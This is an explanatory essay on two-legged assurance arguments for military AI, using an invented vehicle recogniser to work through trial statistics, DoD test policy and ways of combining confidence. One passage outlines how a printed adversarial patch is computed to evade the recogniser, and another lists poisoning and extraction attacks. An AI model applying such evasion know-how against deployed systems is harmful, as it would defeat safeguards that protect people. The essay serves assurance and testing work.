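# How two-legged assurance arguments for military AI fail

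## What the two legs claim and why both are used

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write assurance cases for nuclear reactors, railway signalling and aircraft software, and a regulator or military commander reads them before the system enters service. A two-legged argument is an assurance case that rests on two separate lines of evidence, called legs. For a military AI system, these can be a statistical leg, in which testers use a random sample of expected conditions to estimate how often the system fails through ordinary error, and an adversarial leg, in which testers search for attacks an enemy could use to make it fail.

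### Claim, evidence and assumption

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe a leg as a claim, evidence and assumptions. The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "this software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands". The evidence is what people did and observed, such as a run of trials without a failure. The assumptions are whatever must be true for the evidence to bear on the claim, for instance that the trials resembled real use. Evidence and assumptions together support the claim with some level of confidence, which is the probability an assessor gives to the claim being true. Doubt is one minus that probability.

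Separating evidence from assumptions is useful because they fail in different ways. Everyone involved can see when a trial failure changes the evidence, but a false assumption removes support for the claim without changing the trial record.

An invented example, loosely like systems now in military use, shows how the parts of the argument work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, included automatic target recognition among the AI uses it examined at the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. The department reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

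Suppose that an uncrewed aircraft carries a camera and a vehicle recogniser, a neural network that its developer trained on labelled photographs to mark enemy armoured vehicles and leave everything else unmarked. One trial is one scene. A failure is a missed enemy vehicle or a mark on something else. The programme office wants to field the recogniser over a stated region, against an enemy who will try to fool it, and its assurance case has two legs:

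- Testers drew 4,603 scenes at random from the conditions they expected over that region, and the recogniser made no mistake on any of them.
- The developer hardened the recogniser, which means changing a model to resist attacks, usually by training it on examples of them. Testers then used five known attack methods to make 500 images of vehicles carrying a printed patch that covered at most 5% of the vehicle. None of the 500 fooled the hardened model.

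### The statistical leg

The figure of 4,603 is calculated using the probability of failure on demand, *p*, which is the chance that the system fails on one randomly drawn use. The recogniser succeeds on one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and if the trials are independent, it succeeds on *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The programme office wants to claim that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. To test the claim, suppose that it is false by the narrowest margin, so that *p* is exactly 0.001. The chance of *n* straight successes is then 0.999^*n*. Any larger *p* would make a clean record less likely still, so 0.999^*n* is the best chance that an inadequate system has of getting through. The testers decide how large a chance they will tolerate, here 1%, and look for the smallest *n* that satisfies

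0.999^*n* ≤ 0.01.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = 4.6052 / 0.0010005 ≈ 4,602.9, and rounding up gives 4,603. Bloomfield and Littlewood use the same number for the software of a protection system. The calculation works for any target:

| Claimed failure rate | Confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 99% | 459 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
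| below 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 4,603 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 6,905 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 46,050 |

Raising confidence in a claimed failure rate takes fairly few extra trials, but showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. This is one reason testing alone tends not to be enough to support the claims people would like to make for critical systems.

Testing without a single failure is also hard. If the recogniser fails once, the testers need about 6,640 trials in total to support the same claim. Even a recogniser with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed limit, has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,603 trials. A developer who expects to pass therefore needs a system with a failure rate well below the claimed limit.

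The 99% means that a system that misses the target would pass the test no more than 1% of the time. Turning that into confidence in the claim requires a view of *p* from before the trials. An assessor who starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely will be 99.0% sure, after 4,603 clean trials, that *p* is below 0.001. One with good reason to expect a poor system would be less sure on the same evidence.

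Everything so far assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the operational profile, the mix of conditions that the system will meet in use. For the recogniser, a representative set of trials has the right proportions of desert and town, haze and clear air, high and low sun, and tanks and farm machinery. The profile is a forecast, and someone has to write it down before testers can sample from it. Independence is easy to lose with imagery. Consecutive frames from one video are almost the same picture, so a recogniser that gets one frame right will very probably get the next one right too. If the testers had cut 4,603 frames from thirty flights, their evidence would be worth much closer to thirty independent trials than to 4,603.

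### The adversarial leg

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's inputs rather than the model itself. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, defines evasion more broadly, as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system to get around its intended function or produce inaccurate results.

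To mount a patch attack on the recogniser, an attacker could obtain a copy of the network, or train a substitute that behaves like it, and collect photographs of armoured vehicles that the network marks correctly. The attacker picks an area on the vehicle for the patch and computes how a small change to each pixel there would affect the network's "enemy vehicle" score. The attacker then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, recomputes the effect, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Doing this over many photographs at once, taken from different angles and distances and in different light, yields a pattern that has some chance of still working when printed and seen on a real flight. The patch often looks like coloured noise to a person, who would still easily recognise the vehicle.

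Testers who run such attacks need to know where to stop, because an enemy with no limits can always win, for instance by hiding the tank in a barn. The adversary bound is the stated limit on what attackers can change, what they know and what resources they can use, and the adversarial leg makes its claim only within that limit. The recogniser's assurance case limits the enemy's changes to a patch on at most 5% of the vehicle, but it sets no limit on what the enemy knows about the model or how much computing the enemy can use. Without these limits, the claim is wider and, on a plain reading, covers an enemy who has a full copy of the hardened network and months to work on it.

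The claim can take a strong form or a weak form, and the two are easy to confuse. The strong form is that no attack within the bound makes the system fail. The weak form is that the testers looked for such an attack and did not find one. The 500 images support the weak form. How far they support the strong form depends on how good the search was, and an assessor can learn little about that from the number of images. If a vehicle fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, a 5% patch has 500 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, which allows about 10^3,612 different patches. Researchers can prove the strong form mathematically for certain networks and small enough changes, but 500 unsuccessful attacks are not a proof.

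The formula from the statistical leg also doesn't apply to the 500 images. Zero failures in 500 random trials would support a failure rate below about 0.9% at 99% confidence, but these images are not a random sample of attacks. The enemy won't choose attacks at random either, because an enemy who finds one patch that works will put it on every vehicle.

### Why neither leg is enough alone

Let *q* be the share of uses in which an attack is present, and *a* the chance that an attack succeeds when it is. With *p* now standing for the failure rate on ordinary scenes, the failure rate in the field is

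*r* = (1 − *q*)*p* + *qa*.

The statistical leg gives a limit on *p* but provides almost no evidence about *a*, because random samples of expected conditions rarely contain an attack. If 1 in 10,000 scenes in the operational profile shows a vehicle with a hostile patch, testers would expect about 0.46 such scenes in 4,603 trials and would have a 63% chance of seeing none. A recogniser that every patch defeats could therefore pass the programme with a perfect record more often than not. If the enemy later puts patches on a fifth of the vehicles, *q* becomes 0.2 and *r* rises to about 20%, some 200 times the claimed rate. More trials from the same profile would not help much, because the profile describes conditions before the enemy responded to the recogniser.

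Attack searches leave the opposite gap. They start from images that the model gets right, because an attack on an image it already gets wrong would achieve nothing, so they don't reveal ordinary errors and give no estimate of *p*. A recogniser that misses one vehicle in fifty in fog could withstand all 500 patches if the testers had photographed their vehicles on clear days.

Neither leg measures *q*, which the enemy chooses, so the adversarial leg has to claim that *a* is exactly zero within the bound. If that is true, *r* cannot exceed *p*, however many vehicles the enemy covers with patches of the permitted size. If *a* is small but not zero, say 5%, an enemy who attacks every time raises the failure rate to 5%, and the statistical leg's figure of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies in the field.

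### From software proofs to attack searches

The two-legged argument is much older than current AI. It took shape in British nuclear and defence practice, where engineers had to justify software that they could neither prove perfect nor test for long enough. Bloomfield and Littlewood found two legs in Defence Standard 00-55, a British standard for safety-related military software. One was logical proof, and the other was a probabilistic claim based on statistical analysis. Assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear power station also used a two-legged argument for the software in its main protection system.

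Other engineers paired evidence about the quality of the development process with direct examination of the finished system. Some built one elaborate leg and added a simple one to cover its most serious weakness. Others gave the same evidence to two teams of analysts who did not communicate. Bloomfield and Littlewood observed that there was no agreement on the best structure and that nobody had a formal theory of how much a second leg was worth.

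They argued that a second leg is needed because any single argument may rest on false assumptions or too little evidence. Proof and testing can compensate for each other's weaknesses. A proof that a program matches its formal specification is worth little if the specification misstates what the engineers wanted, but tests against their real requirements can reveal that error. Tests are usually too few to support a very low failure rate by themselves, and a proof can strengthen the case for it.

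When the system is a neural network that recognises vehicles, an attack search replaces the proof of correctness as one of the two legs, because nobody can write a formal specification of what a tank looks like in pixels. The attack search covers only the inputs that the testers tried, whereas a successful proof covers every input that the specification allows.

The purpose of the legs also changes in a less obvious way. In the structure that Bloomfield and Littlewood analysed, both legs support the same claim, much as either of two shutdown systems can stop a reactor, and an assessor rejects the claim if either leg fails to support it. The recogniser's legs support different claims, one about ordinary scenes and one about hostile ones, and the programme office needs both to be true. If one leg fails, the other does not make up for it, so the argument is incomplete even though the file still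 contains two sets of good results.

### What the Department of Defense requires

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the department's independent office for realistic weapons testing, issued it. The manual covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works in its users' hands under realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which examines whether the system survives enemy action and, for a weapon, whether it is lethal. The statistical demands are mostly in the rules for operational testing and the adversarial ones in the rules for live fire testing, though the Department of Defense did not frame these as two legs of an assurance case.

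On the statistical side, the manual calls for "robust statistical analysis" and for test data that represent the conditions of use. Test strategies must include measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds). Test organisations must define the operational space, collect evidence and develop a rationale for performance across all of it. They must also set criteria for whether a test was adequate. Suggested criteria include how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. Planners must allow for possible variation between models trained on the same data. After fielding, testers must be able to detect data drift, a gradual shift in the inputs away from the test data. The manual also provides for an independent test set that the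 developer never sees.

On the adversarial side, live fire testing must include four counter-AI techniques:

| Technique | Definition in the manual's glossary |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data used in training, validation or testing, so as to produce undesirable outcomes |
| Interrogation | Querying an AI system to obtain information, insights or responses |
| Evasion | Manipulating or deceiving an AI system to get around its function or produce inaccurate results |
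| Extraction | Retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques |

The entry for extraction is odd because it describes an ordinary use of AI. In the security literature, the word usually means stealing a model, or the data inside it, by studying its answers. Testers must also consider the larger attack surface that the data, the model and the sensors create. Of the attacks on this list, the recogniser's 500 patched images cover only one variety of evasion. The assurance case includes no evidence on poisoned training data or on what an enemy could learn by querying the model.

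The manual sets no maximum failure rate, confidence level, minimum sample size or adversary bound. Programmes have to set these in their requirements and test plans. There is a reasonable case for this, because a logistics tool and a target recogniser should not be held to the same failure rate. But it also means that two programmes can both comply with tests of very different strength, one with 300 trials and a single attack method, the other with 46,050 trials and a team of skilled attackers.

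The manual covers less than its title suggests. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because testing is most mature there. Until test procedures for them mature, it does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or to generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The vehicle recogniser falls within the manual's scope, but much of what the department has adopted since does not. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, a generative model from Anthropic, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

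The manual still appears to be in force in its original form. In July 2026 the department's list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed it with the date of 9 December 2024 and no change number. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to 8 April 2026, lists no newer instruction on testing. The department has, however, added guidance on method. According to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre for cybersecurity and software, instructions and manuals set out what is required, and guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February 2025, covers testing during development, and the Department of Defense (2025) completed a similar guidebook for autonomous systems that September.

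A revision seems likely. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), GAO concluded that the department needed to update its testing policies to support its own modernisation. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), DOT&E promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals with its partners, and to draw on data from a system's whole life, including the contractor's own tests.

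Programmes may be able to avoid the current manual's requirements before a new manual is issued. A strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, as Kane and Chaudhry describe. Because the manual is department policy, the board seems able to waive many of its detailed demands, but not the laws that require operational testing. Outsiders will also find it harder to see how testers apply the manual. According to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, DOT&E has removed all its public reports from its website, and two members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense about it in August 2026.

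## How much confidence a second leg adds

Engineers add a second leg in the hope that a mistake in one will not undermine the other. Bloomfield and Littlewood expressed this idea as a formula for two legs that support the same claim. The vehicle recogniser's legs support different claims, but a programme office that multiplies its doubt about one leg by its doubt about the other is treating them as if they supported the same claim, so this section starts with the same-claim case.

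### Doubt about the assumptions

Take the statistical leg alone. Let α be the doubt that remains about the claim when the trials have come out clean and every assumption behind them holds. After 4,603 clean trials, α is 1%. An assessor will also have some doubt about the assumptions that the trials were representative and independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood take the cautious view that the claim is false whenever the assumptions are false. The doubt in the claim is then at most

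α × P(assumptions hold) + P(assumptions fail).

With 1% doubt about the assumptions, the total doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. For the recogniser, 10% would not be excessive, because the operational profile is a forecast. That brings the total to 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 10.9%. Ten times as many trials would make α negligible but still leave 10%. More evidence of the same kind cannot reduce the total below 10%, but a leg with different assumptions might.

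### Adding a proof

Bloomfield and Littlewood's main example combines a statistical leg, A, with a leg B that consists of a mathematical proof that the software meets its formal specification. Both support the claim that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Leg B assumes that the specification says what the engineers wanted. If so, the software has no faults and the claim is certainly true, so doubt survives only where B's assumption fails. In that case either A's assumptions hold, which leaves a doubt of α, or they fail too, and the claim counts as false:

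doubt ≤ α × P(A's assumptions hold, B's fail) + P(both fail).

Suppose α is 0.1 and the assessor has 10% doubt about each leg's assumptions. Leg A alone leaves 19% doubt and leg B alone leaves 10%. If the two sets of assumptions fail independently, the chance that only B's fail is 0.09 and the chance that both fail is 0.01. Together, the two legs then leave doubt of 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.019, or 1.9%.

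Most of the result depends on how often the assumptions fail together. If *r* is the chance that both fail, the bound simplifies to 0.01 + 0.9*r*:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions fail | Doubt with two legs |
|---|---|
| 0% (they never fail together) | 1.0% |
| 1% (independent) | 1.9% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 10% (they always fail together) | 10.0% |

In the last row, adding the clean trials to the proof gives no more confidence than the proof alone.

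Bloomfield and Littlewood thought the two legs were unlikely to be independent. If the engineers discovered that their tests misrepresented real use, they would have reason to suspect that they had misunderstood the system's job in general, and so had probably written a poor specification too. Engineers can try to choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but Bloomfield and Littlewood expected these assumptions to be weaker and so to require more evidence in each leg. They also cited a study which found that physicists were too confident for more than a century about how accurately they knew constants such as the speed of light, even though laboratories around the world repeat and review each other's measurements.

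### Replacing the proof with attack tests

Unlike a proof, the recogniser's 500 failed attacks leave some doubt even if every assumption behind them is true. Call this remaining doubt β.

To see what the change costs, suppose for the moment that the attack search supported the same claim as the trials. Let α and β both be 0.1, with 10% doubt about each leg's assumptions and independence between them. When both sets of assumptions hold, a cautious assessor credits only one leg and keeps a doubt of 0.1. The total is

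0.81 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.109.

Replacing the proof with an attack search therefore raises the doubt from 1.9% to 10.9%. Bloomfield and Littlewood also got 10.9% for two statistical legs. The doubt was 2.8% when they assumed the claim is certain if both legs are valid, but they thought this assumption might be unrealistically optimistic.

There is also no good way to calculate β, because the attacks are not a random sample. An assessor has to judge it from how capable the attackers were, how long they worked and what they knew about the model.

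### Whether separate efforts fail separately

The best-known evidence on independence comes from software. Some engineers proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote, assuming the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

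Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The organisers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

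Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Shared faults appeared across both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with other versions. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.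 One explanation Knight and Leveson offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

The experiment covered one application, with programs between 327 and 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show that voting between versions never works. Supporters of the technique criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. At very high reliability, it may be impossible to settle by testing whether versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level, and that the subjective arguments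 for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

The idea is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people starting to generate many programs from one specification. Programs from a single model, or from models trained on much the same code, seem at least as likely to share errors as programs written by students at two universities.

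All this concerns programs, but an assurance case combines arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007) wrote in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* that if independence is as rare among arguments as among programs, people should be sceptical when someone claims 99% confidence from two legs that each give 90%.

### How clean results can raise doubt

Littlewood and Wright studied the same pairing of tests and proof with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities influence which others, with a probability table for each quantity. Their network includes the software's true failure rate and the correctness of both the specification and the oracle, meaning whatever judges each test output right or wrong. Errors in the specification and the oracle can be linked. They pessimistically assume that a faulty oracle passes every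 test and that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds.

In one example, the assessor starts with a 35% chance that the specification is wrong and a 50% chance that the oracle is faulty. Either a successful proof or 4,602 clean tests alone would leave a 12% doubt about the claim. Together they leave 4.5%, a little over a third as much.

The assessor in this example puts the chance that the specification and oracle are both wrong at 10%, compared with 17.5% if the two were independent. This is favourable because it means the weaknesses of the two legs tend not to coincide. The first row below gives Littlewood and Wright's result. The other rows use their formula with a larger overlap and all other inputs unchanged.

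| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt, tests alone | Doubt, proof alone | Doubt, both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (published case) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 17.5% (independent) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.069 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.091 |
| 35% (the oracle is faulty whenever the specification is wrong) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.116 |

Each leg on its own looks almost the same in every row, so an assessor who inspects the legs separately, however carefully, cannot tell whether the second one removes most of the doubt or hardly any.

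Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good news lowered confidence. In one, an assessor who relies on tests alone begins 99.6% confident that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. After 17,921 tests without a failure, that confidence drops to 66.8%. The assessor had expected good but imperfect software, which would fail on around 4 in 10,000 demands if the specification was right, or about seven times in these tests. A faulty oracle would always report no failures, which a working one would rarely do, so the chance that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. Because the assessor associates a faulty oracle with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification with bad software, they also become less confident in the software.

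A second leg can also reduce confidence. In another constructed case, the assessor starts at 80% confidence. A successful proof alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so adding the proof to the tests increases the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. The assessor thinks only about 1% of such programs are free of faults, so a successful proof is surprising, and a wrong specification is one way to explain it.

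Littlewood and Wright found these reversals by numerical search and left open whether real assessors would run into them. They said that some of the inputs seemed unlikely as the beliefs of real experts. The model also assumes that the operational profile is exactly right, which removes one of the main doubts about any statistical leg. They were warning people who feed numbers into belief-network software and accept the output without understanding the reasons for it.

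The recogniser's oracle consists of the people and procedures that label each scene. If the developers expected a few misses in haze and the testers recorded none in 4,603 scenes, someone should check the labels before counting the result in the system's favour. If the labellers only corrected marks suggested by an earlier version of the network, they would tend to overlook the same vehicles as the network, and the test would score those misses as successes.

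### What the recogniser's legs share

The legs in an assurance case for AI can easily have causes of failure in common. Three seem especially likely for the recogniser.

Both legs depend on the oracle, the rule for what counts as an enemy armoured vehicle. If the labelling guide puts a type of vehicle that both sides use into the wrong category, the random scenes and the patched images will carry the same error.

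A simulator can also introduce the same error into both legs. Flying an aircraft over thousands of real scenes is expensive, so a programme might generate some of them with a computer model of terrain, light and camera. If it also uses that model to show how a printed patch looks from the air, a mistake in how the model handles glare or blur could make the random scenes too easy and the patches look weaker than they are.

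Finally, the same team may write both the operational profile and the attack plan. If its engineers do not know that the enemy drapes netting over its vehicles, they will leave netting out of both. Separate teams help, but the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes.

Even a small chance that a single cause defeats both legs raises the doubt substantially. In the test-and-proof example, each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of failing, and the doubt is 1.9% if the failures are independent. If each leg's chance stays at 10% but part of it comes from a common cause with a 2% chance of occurring, the doubt rises to 3.4%. If the common cause has a 5% chance, the doubt rises to 5.7%, three times the figure for independence.

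### Diverse legs and partitioned legs

So far both legs have supported the same claim. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish this arrangement from others that look the same on paper. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and checking assurance cases. They picture an assessor's doubts about a claim as points spread over a rectangle. Each leg clears the points from some region, and confidence is the share of the rectangle that the legs clear.

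Diverse legs address the same doubts in different ways. If the legs are independent, the remaining doubt is the product of their separate doubts. With 95% confidence from one leg and 90% from the other, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which gives 99.5% confidence.

The multiplication relies on a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for a step of the argument to be valid. Here it is that the legs are diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the assessor's confidence in the sideclaim. If that confidence is 90%, the result falls to 89.5%, below the stronger leg alone. This is severe, because the stronger leg still provides some assurance when independence fails. An assessor who fell back on that leg would get 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. But if the doubts about the two legs largely coincide, Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious formula gives only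 the stronger leg's 95%, so the second leg adds no confidence.

Partitioned legs cover different conditions, so each one reduces doubt only about its own. Bloomfield and Rushby weight each leg by its conditions' share of the total concern, and the overall confidence is the weighted average. Legs at 95% and 90% give 92.5% if the weights are equal. Whatever the weights, the total stays between 90% and 95%, so combining partitioned legs can never raise it above the confidence in the stronger leg.

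The recogniser's legs look mostly partitioned, since one covers ordinary scenes and the other covers attacks, though Bloomfield and Rushby do not discuss adversarial testing. The legs overlap somewhat, because a gross defect such as a badly scaled image would probably show up in both, but this overlap justifies only a little extra confidence.

For legs like these, the programme has a problem if either claim is false. The chance of that is between 10% and 15%, depending on how far the doubts overlap, so confidence that both claims are true is only 85% to 90%. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.5%, but that is the chance that both claims are false if they are independent. Confidence that both are true is also lower than the weighted average, because the average describes confidence across a mix of conditions and a fielded system may have to cope with all of them.

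Two parts are also too few. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby take an argument that covers two hazards and add a third part for the hazards occurring together and anything else. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. They then multiply by 99% confidence that the list of parts is complete, which gives 89.6%.

The recogniser's third partition contains whatever neither leg covers, such as patches larger than 5% of the vehicle, decoys, and weather that the profile left out. It also contains untested combinations of conditions that the legs cover separately. For example, fog is in the profile and patches are in the attack plan, but a patched vehicle in fog is outside both legs if the testers photographed their patched vehicles on clear days. Suppose that ordinary conditions have a weight of 60%, attacks within the adversary bound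 30%, and the third partition 10%. If the assessor, with no evidence about the third partition, is 20% confident that the recogniser would cope there, the weighted average is 0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 86%.

| How the assessor combines legs at 95% and 90% | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Diverse and independent | 99.5% |
| Diverse, with no credit for the weaker leg | 95% |
| Partitioned, equal weights | 92.5% |
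| Partitioned, with a third part that neither leg covers | 86% |
| Both claims must be true, worst case | 85% |

All five rows use the same test results. The doubt is 28 times greater in the fourth row than in the first, and the only difference between those rows is what the assessor believes each leg covers.

The weights are also a problem in a military case. Engineers can estimate how much of a nuclear reactor's risk comes from each hazard, and the hazards do not react to the estimate. An enemy will shift the weight to the partition where confidence is lowest. An average that uses peacetime weights will then look too good, so the lowest figure among the partitions, here 20%, should appear beside it.

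Partitioning assumes that each leg's confidence rests on its own evidence. When one leg's conclusion is a premise of the other, even the weighted average is too high.

### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Many engineers distrust calculations like these. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published techniques. They tried to reproduce each technique's worked example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. For the other three, they either had no example they could reproduce or had one that was unsuitable for building a fair variant. Littlewood and Wright's paper was not among the twelve because it does not propose a general method for assessors to use.

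In six techniques, good evidence in one place could hide missing or contrary evidence in another. One test argument covered 21 hazards and scored 0.801 for overall safety. Changing the evidence on one hazard to point strongly towards danger lowered the score only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable under that technique. In another technique, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

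Graydon and Holloway also objected that the techniques need figures for how well each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, and that nobody has a trustworthy source for those figures. They concluded that, without strong direct evidence that the results are reliable, there was no plausible justification for using these techniques to decide which critical systems to field.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method checks the logic of an argument before it calculates anything. Reviewers must first accept every supporting claim as true, so an argument with one hopeless branch never gets a score. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they explain that the number is only one of four views of an assurance case, alongside its logical soundness, its defeaters (specific reasons why a claim or a step may be false) and the risks that remain. They handle an incomplete list of hazards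 by treating completeness as a sideclaim and multiplying by the confidence in it. If confidence in the list is 85%, confidence in safety is 76.5%, and if the first is close to zero, so is the second.

The reply works for the extreme cases but less well for moderately weak legs. Suppose the claim about ordinary conditions has a weight of 90% and a confidence of 99%, and the claim about attacks has a weight of 10% and a confidence of 70%. A reviewer might accept both claims as true, and the average confidence would be 96%. Someone who saw only that average would not guess that the claim about attacks had a 30% chance of being wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby intend assessors to look at the figure for every claim, which would expose the weak leg, but a commander is more likely to see only the average.

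They do not fully answer the question about inputs either. They describe the probabilities in one of their own examples as "plucked from the air" and argue that the relationships between the figures matter more than the figures themselves. They also acknowledge that practitioners in several surveys and interviews showed little enthusiasm for numerical methods. But words can mislead as well as numbers. They cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and the Challenger disaster, when managers relied on risk figures that understated how much they did not know.

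It seems reasonable to use the confidence figures for a two-legged argument to compare structures, not to certify a system. If the legs in the recogniser's case deserved 99% and 97% confidence instead of 95% and 90%, multiplying the doubts would give 99.97% confidence, but the three-part average would still be only about 90%. Better evidence within the two legs barely narrows the gap between these results, because most of the remaining doubt lies in conditions that neither leg covers.

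Graydon and Holloway suggested research to test whether the absolute figures mean anything. Different assessors could apply a technique to the same argument to see whether they reach similar results, and researchers could compile historical records to see whether systems with low assessed confidence later had more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report supports its method with probability theory and worked examples, which cannot show how well an assessor's 90% confidence matches what happens in the field.

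## Attacks outside the assumed adversary bound

Some conditions that neither leg covers arise by chance, such as weather left out of the operational profile, but the enemy chooses the rest. An enemy who learns that small patches do not fool the recogniser will try something else, and the adversarial leg's claim covers only attacks within the adversary bound. The claim can therefore be true and still give no assurance against the enemy's next attack.

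### How the limit drops out of the claim

Let *S* be the set of changes that the bound allows, which for the recogniser means every printed patch covering at most 5% of the vehicle. The claim in the adversarial leg is that no change in *S* makes the recogniser fail. Let *T* be the set of changes that the enemy can make. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one for whom *T* contains everything in *S* and more. The claim would still be true if the recogniser resisted every patch in *S* and failed on everything else in *T*. It would be false if the search had missed a successful attack inside the bound.

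The earlier formula gives the field failure rate as *r* = (1 − *q*)*p* + *qa*, where *q* is the share of uses with an attack present and *a* is the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose that attacks inside the bound never succeed. If a share *s* of attacks falls outside it, and those succeed with probability *b*, then *a* = *sb*. With *p* at 0.001, *q* at 0.2, *s* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.6, the failure rate is about 6.1%, some 60 times the claimed rate. If the enemy notices that patches do not work and stops using them, *s* rises to 1 and the failure rate to about 12%. The 500 patched images provide no information about *b*, and the enemy chooses *s*.

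Few engineers would dispute any of this, but the limit tends to disappear as people summarise the result for each other. The recogniser's paperwork might run like this:

| Document | What it states | What the writer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | None of 500 images fooled the model. Each showed a vehicle with a printed patch on at most 5% of its area, made by one of five known methods. | Nothing |
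| Programme summary | The model resisted every adversarial patch in testing. | The size of the patches and the number of methods |
| Briefing | The model is robust to adversarial attack. | That the attacks were all patches |
| Fielding decision | The recogniser is suitable for use against an enemy who will try to fool it. | That the claim had any limit |

The adversary bound can be lost without anyone lying, as each writer shortens the previous writer's sentence. The simplest protection is to write the bound into the claim, so that anyone who copies the claim copies the bound too.

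### What a bound limits

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a full description of an attacker should include the attacker's goal, what they know about the model, how many times they can query it, what changes they can make, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

They sorted the possible changes into five classes. The tightest allows only changes that a person could not detect. The next three allow, in turn, any change that preserves the content of a particular image, any input that would not look suspicious, and any input that carries a required payload. The loosest has no restriction. An enemy tank belongs in the payload class, because it must still drive and shoot but need not look like any particular tank. The recogniser's 5% rule is much tighter than the payload class.

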